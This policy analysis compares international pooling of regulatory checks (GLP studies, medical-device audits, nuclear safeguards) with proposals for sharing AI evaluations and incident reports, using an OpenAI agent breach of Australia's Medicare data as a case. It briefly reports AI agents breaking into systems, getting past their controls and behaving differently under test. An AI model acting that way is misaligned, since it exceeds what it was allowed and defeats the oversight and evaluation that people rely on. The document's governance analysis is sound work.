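The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has become stricter about the studies it receives. A project it funded checked 784 of them between December 2022 and June 2024 (Van Haver and Magrans Sorio, 2025, *GLP Studies Verification by EFSA*). For products other than pesticides, EFSA now checks the paperwork of every study that claims to follow good laboratory practice (GLP). It examines some more closely, choosing them partly at random and partly because the laboratory or country has had problems before. If doubts remain, it asks the laboratory's monitoring authority to audit the study.

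This has caused friction with companies. In June 2025 EFSA told makers of genetically modified crops that laboratories must be certified for the specific type of study they conduct, and that it might request an audit if the last inspection was more than three years before the study began. In *Verification of GLP status of facilities conducting GMO studies* (2025), the applicants objected that the OECD treats three years as a guideline, that American and European authorities monitor laboratories differently, and that EFSA had allowed no transition period. Their complaint about timing seems fair, because a company can't make a foreign government inspect a laboratory sooner. But EFSA can't inspect laboratories itself, so without a way to question studies, it would have to trust every foreign inspector completely.

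### One audit for five regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share inspections of medical device manufacturers. An auditor visits a manufacturer and checks its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing and making products and handling complaints. All five countries use the resulting report. They tested the idea from 2014 to 2016 and judged it viable in 2017, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The EU, the UK and Singapore are observers.

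Each country decides what the audit counts for. *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* describes the differences.

| Country | Use of the shared audit |
|---|---|
| Canada | Requires it for all but the lowest-risk devices |
| Brazil | Uses it to issue certificates of good manufacturing practice |
| Japan | May skip its own site visit and review the manufacturer remotely |
| Australia | Uses it to avoid repeating audits |
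| United States | Accepts it in place of routine inspections |

The United States still sends its own inspectors to investigate suspected problems, check whether a company has fixed them, and carry out inspections connected with approving a product. McCarty (2025) reports in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits* that the FDA cannot use the shared audits for decisions before a device goes on sale. A regulator can therefore join a pooled system for routine work and keep its own staff for the cases that matter most.

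The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, usually a commercial certification firm, from a list that the five regulators recognise. The regulators assess these firms and watch some of their audits. An auditor that finds a serious threat to public health, or signs of fraud, must alert the regulators within five working days. Governments need fewer inspectors under this system, but the auditor's income depends on the company it examines.

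A European scandal shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer pays its auditor. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, was auditing its quality system. PIP hid the silicone before announced audits, and French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The audits were not part of MDSAP, but MDSAP auditors are in a similar position. The case supports the FDA's decision to keep doing its own inspections when it has specific reasons for suspicion.

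Cost has been another complaint. Canada made the shared audit compulsory in 2019, and some small manufacturers said it cost too much to justify selling there. One audit can replace several for a company that sells in all five countries, but a company that sells only in Canada gains nothing from the other four regulators accepting it.

### Two teams of nuclear inspectors

The IAEA, which helps run the reporting system for reactor events, also checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to build them. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already did similar work in the EU. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and account for the uranium and plutonium in civil plants. European governments did not want two full sets of inspections, but countries elsewhere did not want Europeans to inspect themselves. Under an agreement that took effect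 in 1977, the IAEA makes full use of Euratom's system but also takes its own measurements.

For about 15 years the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work and argued over their roles. In 1992 they agreed that one person should do each job wherever possible. They began to share cameras, seals, measuring instruments and laboratory analysis, with protections that let both trust the data. The IAEA still draws its own conclusion about each country every year.

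Random checks help an inspectorate rely on a partner without repeating everything. Suppose a plant has *N* containers, *d* of them have false records, and inspectors accept a probability β of missing all the false ones. The number they need to check is roughly:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))*

If 10 of 300 containers have false records, inspectors need to check about 62 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. They must choose the containers themselves, and the operator must not know in advance which ones they will check.

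Euratom and the IAEA also have separate powers. The European Commission can warn a company, place it under administration or withdraw its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a fuel plant at Lingen in Germany under administration after the plant mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The IAEA deals with governments. It can report a government to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

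Euratom's worst failure came before it worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1968 about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate left Antwerp by ship for Genoa and never arrived. It probably went to Israel. Euratom discovered the loss, but the public did not learn of it until 1977. An inspectorate that belongs to the governments it inspects has reasons to keep quiet about such losses, which is a strong argument for letting an outside body reach its own conclusions.

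The IAEA has made serious mistakes too. In the 1980s, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries, including those in the EU in 2004, later gave the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared activity. Shared AI evaluations could have the same blind spot. Institutes might agree about every model a developer submitted and know nothing about a stronger one it was using internally.

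### What governments share about AI models

The international network of government AI institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Its early joint exercises were mainly about how to test.

In the first exercise, in 2024, institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. In the second, they used the same harmful requests in ten languages and compared human graders with AI ones. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI graders needed human checks. The third, published in July 2025, examined whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how to test their hacking skills. None of these exercises certified a model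 or obliged a government to accept the results, so they resemble the early work on chemical test methods more than MAD.

British and American institutes have come closer to sharing evaluations of specific products. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports. Each ran its own tests and drew on the other's expertise, much as the IAEA and Euratom divide work.

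The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with both companies in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. This access depends on the agreements rather than on a general law requiring companies to submit models, although a government can press an unwilling company in other ways, such as through export controls or its own purchasing. Other governments see the results only if the US government or the company shares them.

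The Hiroshima process covers more companies but offers much less detail. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Because the answers describe a company's general practices, a regulator cannot use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to release.

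The reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office are closer to what a regulator needs. Under the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, a developer writes a report before putting a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies that have not signed must still meet the AI Act's testing and documentation requirements. The office can also demand access to a model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so.

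Other countries have no right to these reports. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that adequately protect it. The EU could use this to give Australia or Japan a model report, and each could then apply its own law. But the reports are written to show that a model meets a European standard, so another regulator would also need the underlying results.

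Nobody in any of these arrangements checks the testers the way OECD members check each other's laboratory inspectors. Developers often run the tests themselves or pay the outside firms that do. They also control how much access those firms get, and a firm that displeases a developer could lose access to its next model.

### Why an AI test is harder to reuse

A chemical has the same structure in every country, so a study done in Japan still applies in Canada, but an AI model changes whenever its developer retrains it. The model's behaviour also depends on the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and on filters that block dangerous answers. An institute may test a version without filters to find out what the model can do, while the public uses a version with them. Tests of both versions are useful, but a regulator that confused them would badly misjudge the product.

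Effort can change a result even more than the version. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

*1 − 0.95^k*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Two honest institutes could therefore report 5% and 92% for the same model and task. Tools also affect the score, since a model that can run code and read the errors may solve problems it fails when it must answer in one go. A determined attacker would probably use many attempts and good tools, so a low score on a brief test gives little reassurance.

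Small samples add uncertainty. In the joint test of o1, the model solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. With so few challenges, the 45% score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the ten-point lead might reflect chance as much as ability. A government that read only the two scores could easily miss this.

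Tests also become less reliable with use. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Repeating a test exactly, which is good practice in a chemistry laboratory, can make both problems worse.

Keeping the questions private protects the test but stops other governments from checking it. Some details are also dangerous in themselves, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or correct answers about growing a pathogen. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the officials best able to judge a model's answers hold classified knowledge they may not be able to share with a foreign institute, or even with the developer.

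Models with public weights avoid some of these difficulties because any institute can download the same file, run it on its own computers and repeat a test without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the American centre tested downloaded versions of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The American government had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Chinese researchers could run the same models and challenge it, though they could not do the same with an American model whose weights are secret.

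### What a reusable evaluation report would contain

A second authority needs enough information to decide whether a test applies to the product it is reviewing and whether the tester ran it properly. The following contents would cover most of that.

| What the report records | Why another authority needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, system prompt, filters and settings | To confirm that the test applies to the model on sale |
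| The risk under test, and the result that would have caused concern | To apply its own threshold to the same evidence |
| The number and origin of the tasks, and whether they were public | To judge whether the model may have trained on them |
| Tools, attempts, computing budget, time and expert help | To tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Results for each task, repeat runs, discarded runs and comparisons with people or other models | To calculate the uncertainty and compare its own results |
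| Internet access, containment and any unplanned actions by the model | To repeat the test safely and find related incidents |
| Who ran and paid for the test, and what the developer could see or change | To judge how independent it was |
| What the tester withheld, and who holds it | To request the missing details |
| Changes to the model or its use that call for a new test | To know when the result has expired |

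It can be hard to confirm that a model is the same version described in a report. A developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file, which changes if anyone alters the file. But an authority that reaches the model only over the internet cannot calculate the hash itself. It could instead run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with those in the report. This would reveal large changes but might miss small ones, so the developer should also have to sign a statement that the version is the same and face a penalty if the statement is false.

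The institute that ran the test could keep the dangerous details, including the questions and full transcripts, in a sealed annex. The general report would give the type of risk, the method and the overall result. Cleared officials from other countries could read the annex at the institute. Laboratories already archive raw data for inspectors in a similar way. Countries without cleared specialists would still have to trust the summary, and rivals might refuse each other's officials.

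Institutes could also check results by sampling, as nuclear inspectors do. If a developer misreported 20 results out of 1,000, an institute that repeated about 109 tasks of its own choosing would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the misreported ones. A different answer wouldn't prove fraud, because models can respond differently each time, so the institute would have to repeat each doubtful task several times. This would still take much less work than running the whole evaluation again.

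Governments could agree on how to record AI tests sooner than on which tests to run. Chemicals regulators built their 160 test methods over more than four decades, while an AI test can be out of date within a year. The laboratory rules on named responsibility, quality checks and archives would suit almost any method. With common records, Japan could accept the transcripts of a British test, disagree with the British conclusion and still avoid repeating the work. Japan would need some assurance about the institute that made the records, though, and the network's members could provide it by inspecting one another, as the OECD's laboratory monitors do.

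## Could each country still hold developers to account?

A government that accepts a foreign laboratory's study of a pesticide can still block the pesticide's sale. Few governments have similar power over AI developers, whose models usually reach the public without a licence. To hold developers to account, they must instead be able to read the full report, ask follow-up questions, reach their own conclusions and impose penalties. Their authorities must also remain accountable within their own country. Pooling could weaken each of these four abilities, and the Medicare breach can be used to check by how much.

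### The Medicare breach under each design

None of these systems existed in 2026, so this is a thought experiment. It assumes that a law in force that June clearly covered the breach, that OpenAI obeyed it, and that developers had to report an incident within five days of learning of it, which is the limit for serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's voluntary code. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due on 17 August under every design, 24 days before the company actually wrote to Services Australia. No design would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

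With a single custodian, OpenAI would have filed once, perhaps with an office in Geneva. If the custodian had to forward every report within a day, the Australian government would have heard on 18 August. If its staff had first taken the 72 hours that disease outbreak rules give governments to assess and report an event, the Australian government would have heard on 20 August. These few days matter less than the terms of the agreement, which would decide whether Australia received OpenAI's own account or a summary, and whether the custodian had to ask OpenAI or the US government before sharing it. Officials who wanted the agent's logs would have had to go through the custodian, which could demand them only if its members had given it that power.

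Parliament would have learned less. Senator Fatima Payman could still have made a minister table the government's correspondence, but much of it would have been letters from the custodian. Senators could not have forced the custodian's director to explain a delay or an omission. They already have this problem with foreign companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear at the October hearing and sent Kwon.

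Under a system where developers report only to their home country, OpenAI would have told an American authority, and Australia would have waited for that authority to pass the news on. American legislators can press OpenAI harder than Australian ones can, but they don't always get the full story either. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an American AI firm. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

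Under a system where developers report to the country where the incident happened, OpenAI would have told an Australian regulator on 17 August. The regulator could have demanded the logs and fined the company for refusing. The regulator's head would have had to face senators at estimates hearings, where they regularly question officials about their agencies. Ministers would also have been better prepared. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. If Marles had already had a report, he could have asked Altman about the breach in person.

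But each regulator would have seen only its own country's part. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, and only a few of them can be Australian.

With a common form, OpenAI would have sent the same report on 17 August to Australia and to every other authority whose law covered the event. Australia's regulator would have had the same powers as under national reporting, and could also have seen who else held the report, called them and compared OpenAI's answers. Ministers would have had less control over publicity. Information Age describes documents in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. A leak would have been even more likely with officials in several countries holding the same report.

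| Design | When Canberra hears | Who can demand the logs | Who answers to Australia's parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September, though staff read the email on the 11th | Possibly one Australian review board | Ministers, and an OpenAI executive who agreed to attend |
| Single custodian | 18 to 20 August | The custodian, if its members allow it | Ministers, for what the custodian sent them |
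| National, home country only | When Washington passes it on | American authorities | Ministers, for what Washington sent them |
| National, country of the incident | 17 August | Australia's regulator | The regulator and its minister |
| Common form | 17 August | Australia's regulator, and other recipients under their own laws | The regulator and its minister |

The review board in the table is the Cyber Incident Review Board, which parliament created in 2024. It reviews significant cybersecurity incidents without assigning blame, and can compel organisations to give it information if they refuse a voluntary request, according to Mondaq's *Australia introduces comprehensive cyber security legislation*. It is unclear whether a breach that ministers called minor would count as significant, or whether the board could enforce a demand against a company in California. The government instead had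 the breach reviewed by a team led by the prime minister's department.

A country's right to demand logs is only as strong as its leverage over the company. Australia plans to apply its new rules to frontier AI companies that wish to operate there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A company that refused to comply could presumably put its Australian business at risk. Chile and Kenya have much less leverage. A custodian acting for a hundred countries could request logs on behalf of governments whose own requests a developer might ignore. This is probably the best argument that a custodian would strengthen accountability, but it holds only if the members agree to punish a developer that refuses.

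Australia does equally well on all four abilities under national reporting to the country of the incident and under the common form, but the common form also lets it see what other governments know. It does worse under the single custodian, unless the custodian's rules address several dangers that the other designs largely avoid.

### Immunity and secrecy

Governments give international organisations legal immunity so that no single member's courts can control them. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, nobody can take the UN to court unless it waives its immunity. The convention also protects the UN's archives, including documents it holds but does not own. If a UN body held a developer's report and Australia prosecuted that developer, Australian courts could not order the UN body to produce the report.

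The UN has relied on this immunity even after causing serious harm. In 2010 its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and a US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

National freedom-of-information laws do not apply to international organisations either, though some organisations have their own disclosure rules. Since 2010 the World Bank has treated its documents as public unless an exception applies, and people who are refused can appeal, in some cases to a panel of outside experts. But one exception covers information that governments or companies supplied in confidence, and nearly everything an AI custodian held would fit that description.

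Pooled reporting can also limit what a government may release to its own public. Section 33 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act exempts material that an international organisation has given the government in confidence. If a custodian forwarded OpenAI's report in confidence, Australian officials might have to refuse a journalist's request for it. That exemption would not cover a report sent directly by OpenAI, although the company could still object that the report contained trade secrets.

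A country can still hold developers to account if its law requires them to send the original report to its own authority, whatever they send the custodian of the pooled reports. If both filings use the same form, the second takes almost no work. The larger drawback is that developers will be less candid if they think a court or a newspaper may one day read the report. European aviation law instead keeps reports from the public to encourage people to file them.

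Companies have their own reasons to worry about immunity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) holds confidential information about chemical plants in its member countries. Under its treaty, it is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality. In serious cases the director-general can waive a staff member's immunity, and a commission settles confidentiality disputes between the organisation and its members. An AI agreement could copy these rules, but a developer whose secrets leaked would still have to persuade a government to take up its case.

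### Pressure from members

An international body depends on its members for money and staff, and they can press it to keep quiet. In 2017 the World Bank was asking governments for more capital while it prepared *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of business regulation. A law firm the bank later hired found that staff had changed China's data after pressure from senior managers, which kept China in 78th place when it would have fallen to 85th. The bank ended the series in 2021.

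Members can also remove the head of a secretariat. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. His defenders said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the organisation already had a new director.

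The pressure on an AI custodian would probably come from the United States and China, the countries with the most to hide and the most money to contribute. They could press for delay without asking the custodian to falsify anything. In the thought experiment, an American official could have asked the custodian to hold OpenAI's report until the company had finished checking the facts, which was the reason OpenAI gave for its own delay.

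Under the International Health Regulations, if a government turns down WHO's offer to work with it on an outbreak, WHO may still share what it knows with other countries when the danger is serious enough. An AI custodian could have the same right to warn affected countries, even if a developer or its home government objected. But some governments would then tell the custodian less or refuse to join.

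Published statistics would make gaps in reporting easier to notice. The custodian could list how many reports it received, how many it forwarded and how many days forwarding took. The IAEA does part of this for lost or stolen nuclear material, publishing yearly totals and keeping the details for member governments. AI totals would be harder to anonymise, since readers could often guess which of a few companies had reported a loss of control.

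An outside auditor could compare the date each report reached the secretariat with the date the secretariat sent it on. Interpol, the international police organisation, has an independent commission that checks the data in its files and can order corrections. But an auditor would add another group of people who can read sensitive reports, and governments would argue over who they should be.

These measures reveal pressure on the custodian after it has been applied. If Australia already has OpenAI's original report, nobody gains much by pressing the custodian to withhold its copy.

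### One store, one target

Attackers have already targeted bodies of this kind. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which holds drug companies' confidential applications, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. They took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before it was posted.

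For financial reports, the European Supervisory Authorities judged that a single hub, with national authorities keeping copies, would be only marginally riskier than national reporting. The Authorities already planned a central database under either arrangement. AI reporting has no such database yet, so a custodian would create a new target for attackers.

A custodian can also fail without being attacked. Security teams around the world identify software flaws by their numbers in the CVE catalogue, which an American non-profit runs with money from the US government. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing, and the government then extended it for 11 months. Other countries had built security tools that relied on the catalogue, but they had no control over its funding.

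A full copy in each country solves the problem of availability and makes leaks more likely. Suppose that every store, central or national, has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, and that the leaks are independent. If 20 countries each keep a complete set of reports, the chance that at least one set leaks is:

*1 − 0.98^20 = 33%*

With a single store, the chance of a leak would be 2%. If each country instead keeps only the reports that concern it, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 33%, but each leak exposes only a fraction of the reports. If every report went to just one country, the average share exposed each year would be 2%, the same as with the single store. Reports about widely used models will go to many countries, so the real average would be higher. The calculation also assumes that a central store is as likely to leak as a national one, although it could probably afford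 better security and would certainly attract more determined attackers.

Giving each country copies of relevant reports is therefore a better safeguard than giving it copies of everything. The most dangerous details, such as working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, could stay with the developer or a single authority until a recipient showed that it needed them. Each exception weakens the right to the full report, so the law would have to specify who decides when to allow one.

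### Losing the habit of asking

Officials who can read a custodian's summary may stop doing their own work, and their government may then see no reason to pay them. Aviation regulators learned the danger of this from the Boeing 737 MAX. European officials had relied heavily on the American regulator, the FAA, to certify the aircraft, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel then found that the FAA had known too little about the flight-control software involved. The EU's aviation safety agency still employed people with the skills to check the aircraft, so it reviewed the changes itself, made its own test flights, and let the aircraft return two months after the FAA had.

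Australia may soon face a similar choice over evaluations. The parliamentary committee on AI wants evaluators inside developers' laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems. For laboratories that train models abroad, it suggests meeting the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Most leading developers train their models abroad, so British or American evaluators would probably do much of the work. Australia would get better evidence than it could gather alone, but its officials would have to rely on other people's conclusions unless some of them took part in the tests.

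To safeguard direct follow-up, the national authority keeps a legal right to question the developer without going through the custodian, and enough staff to use it. In the earlier illustration of one incident and four authorities, answering later questions took 40 hours, while a common form or a single filing saved 12 to 16 hours. A custodian could save the developer more time by taking over the questioning than by taking over only the forms, but the national authority would then lose one of the four abilities. A shared list of questions and answers would be a reasonable compromise, as long as an authority could still ask a question already on it.

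Britain's experience with Euratom suggests that governments should not give up their own staff lightly. Euratom had been checking British nuclear material since the 1970s. Britain left Euratom along with the EU in January 2020, but the checks continued until the transition period ended that December. Britain's own regulator had until then to recruit and train inspectors and build a system to account for the material.

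### Refused access, and leaving

When Britain's transition out of the EU ended, its police lost access to the Schengen Information System, a database of wanted and missing people and stolen property. The withdrawal agreement ended Britain's right to use any database set up under EU law, and the police had to remove other countries' alerts from their own systems. A custodian of pooled AI reports could cut a country off more selectively, after a quarrel with the host government or over unpaid dues. Its rules might also let whoever supplied a report decide who could see it, just as Interpol lets countries restrict access to the data they provide.

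The chemical weapons treaty gives members a firmer right to see what others report. The OPCW must routinely give every member the declarations that other members file, including information about their chemical industries. Members use the declarations to judge for themselves whether others are complying.

A similar right for AI could defeat its own purpose, because the US government would probably refuse to join if every member could read every report. A Chinese official could then read OpenAI's account of how its agent got past its controls, and Trump has already said that the leader in AI shouldn't open up to its rivals. A narrower right, limited to incidents that affected a member's own territory or people, would have let Australia but not China read the report on the Medicare breach. The custodian would still have to send every member short warnings so that countries could learn from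 each other's near misses.

Members also need a way to leave. An agreement could let a departing country keep every report it had been entitled to receive, provided it kept them confidential. The remaining members would have little means of enforcing this, so some developers might disclose less.

A large member could do more damage by leaving than a small one. The United States, for years WHO's largest funder, left in January 2026 after giving a year's notice. If it left an AI custodian, American developers might stop filing reports there. Australia would still receive reports if its own law required them, which is another reason to keep the legal duty national.

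### Who punishes

Few governments would give up the power to penalise developers, but keeping it may not be enough, because a regulator may not be allowed to use a developer's incident report. Australia already limits how agencies can use information that organisations volunteer about serious cyber incidents, because some had feared that it would be used against them. The law firm Ashurst, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill*, warned that the limits would not necessarily prevent criminal investigations.

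The parliamentary committee wants to extend this protection to reports that the law requires from AI companies. Regulators could not use the information in these reports to impose penalties, but they could still punish a company based on evidence from their own investigations. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not committed to them.

Under a rule like this, the regulator uses the report to decide where to look and bases any penalty on the logs and answers it then obtains. A country that kept its power to fine but left the questioning to a custodian might have nothing to base a fine on. The custodian's immunity would make this worse, because the regulator could not compel the custodian to release its file.

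With national penalties, one fault could lead to fines in a dozen countries, or in none if each waited for another to act. Governments could agree to take earlier fines into account, as long as each could still decide that those fines were too low.

Ordinary criminal law would still apply under all three designs. Jose and Thomas report that after the breach became public, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged policymakers to consider enforcing existing hacking laws before writing new ones. Prosecutors would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and much of that would be in the company's own records.

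### When the custodian becomes a conduit

Some of these safeguards improve the custodian and others take away its control over the reports.

| Safeguard | What the custodian can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Legal right to the original report | Shorten, delay or withhold it |
| Full copy of relevant reports held nationally | Cut a country off from its own incidents |
| Direct follow-up with the developer | Control the questions and answers |
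| Penalties kept national | Decide whether a developer broke a country's law |
| Right to leave with one's data | Use the files to keep a member from leaving |
| Outside audit | Hide delays and omissions |
| Published statistics | Hide how many reports it receives |

Audits and statistics make misconduct easier to detect, but leave the custodian in charge of its store. With the right to the original, a national copy and direct follow-up together, the custodian only passes reports on, for the purposes of accountability. Australia would have the report, the right to ask about it and the power to act, and the custodian would control none of them.

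A conduit that also stores nothing probably isn't worth building for AI. It would save developers little work, because they would still have to answer each country's own questions. A shared desk that took calls at night would help some countries, but Services Australia already had a cybersecurity centre that ran around the clock. OpenAI wrote to the wrong mailbox, and an up-to-date list of emergency contacts would have solved that problem at almost no cost.

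A custodian that keeps its own copies of reports for analysis is more useful, because national rights do not stop it from comparing them. It could group the incidents behind OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, check whether other companies' agents had failed in the same way, and warn countries that had not yet noticed anything. Governments without a regulator would gain most, while those with one would mainly learn about incidents abroad.

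Governments could get this analysis without depending on the custodian for access to reports. Developers would send the common form directly to every authority entitled to it, as well as to the custodian. If hackers shut the custodian down or a powerful member silenced it, every country would still have its own reports. Countries would need to fund their own staff and a share of the custodian's. The custodian would also remain an attractive target, though its members could reduce the risk by leaving the most dangerous technical details out of its copies.
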